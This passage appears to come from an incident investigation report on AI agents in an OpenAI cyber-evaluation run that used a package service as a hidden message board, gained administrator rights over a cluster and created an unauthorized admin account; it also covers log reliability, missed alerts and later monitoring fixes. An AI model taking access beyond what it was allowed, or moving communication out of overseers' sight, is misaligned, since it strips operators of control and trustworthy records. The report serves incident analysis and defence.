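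OpenAI supplied both of these records, unlike Hugging Face's server logs. The company also set the dates the investigation covered, searched for the relevant transcripts and had the right to redact the published report. It stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators found no sign of redaction. They praised its cooperation, and OpenAI gave them a much larger dataset when they pointed out gaps in the first. But they had no direct access to its systems, so they could not search for transcripts OpenAI had missed.

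The copy of the message board may also contain altered messages, because OpenAI made it on July 20 and agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran the board by July 19. The investigators think significant changes are unlikely, since the agents had little reason to make them. An append-only copy outside the cluster, made while the agents were running, would have been firmer evidence.

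Some records worked as intended but did not lead people to act. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and learned that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after the service had failed, responders found an unauthorized administrator account. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered, so better protection for the logs would not have changed this decision.

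OpenAI has since moved high-risk code into virtual machines, narrowed network access and begun adding sensors to the host machines. It now also monitors models' reasoning during training and evaluation, and estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The sensors could provide a second record of agents' activity if agents cannot access them. OpenAI's published plan does not specify which programs may write to the transcripts or whether anyone outside the company will hold a copy.
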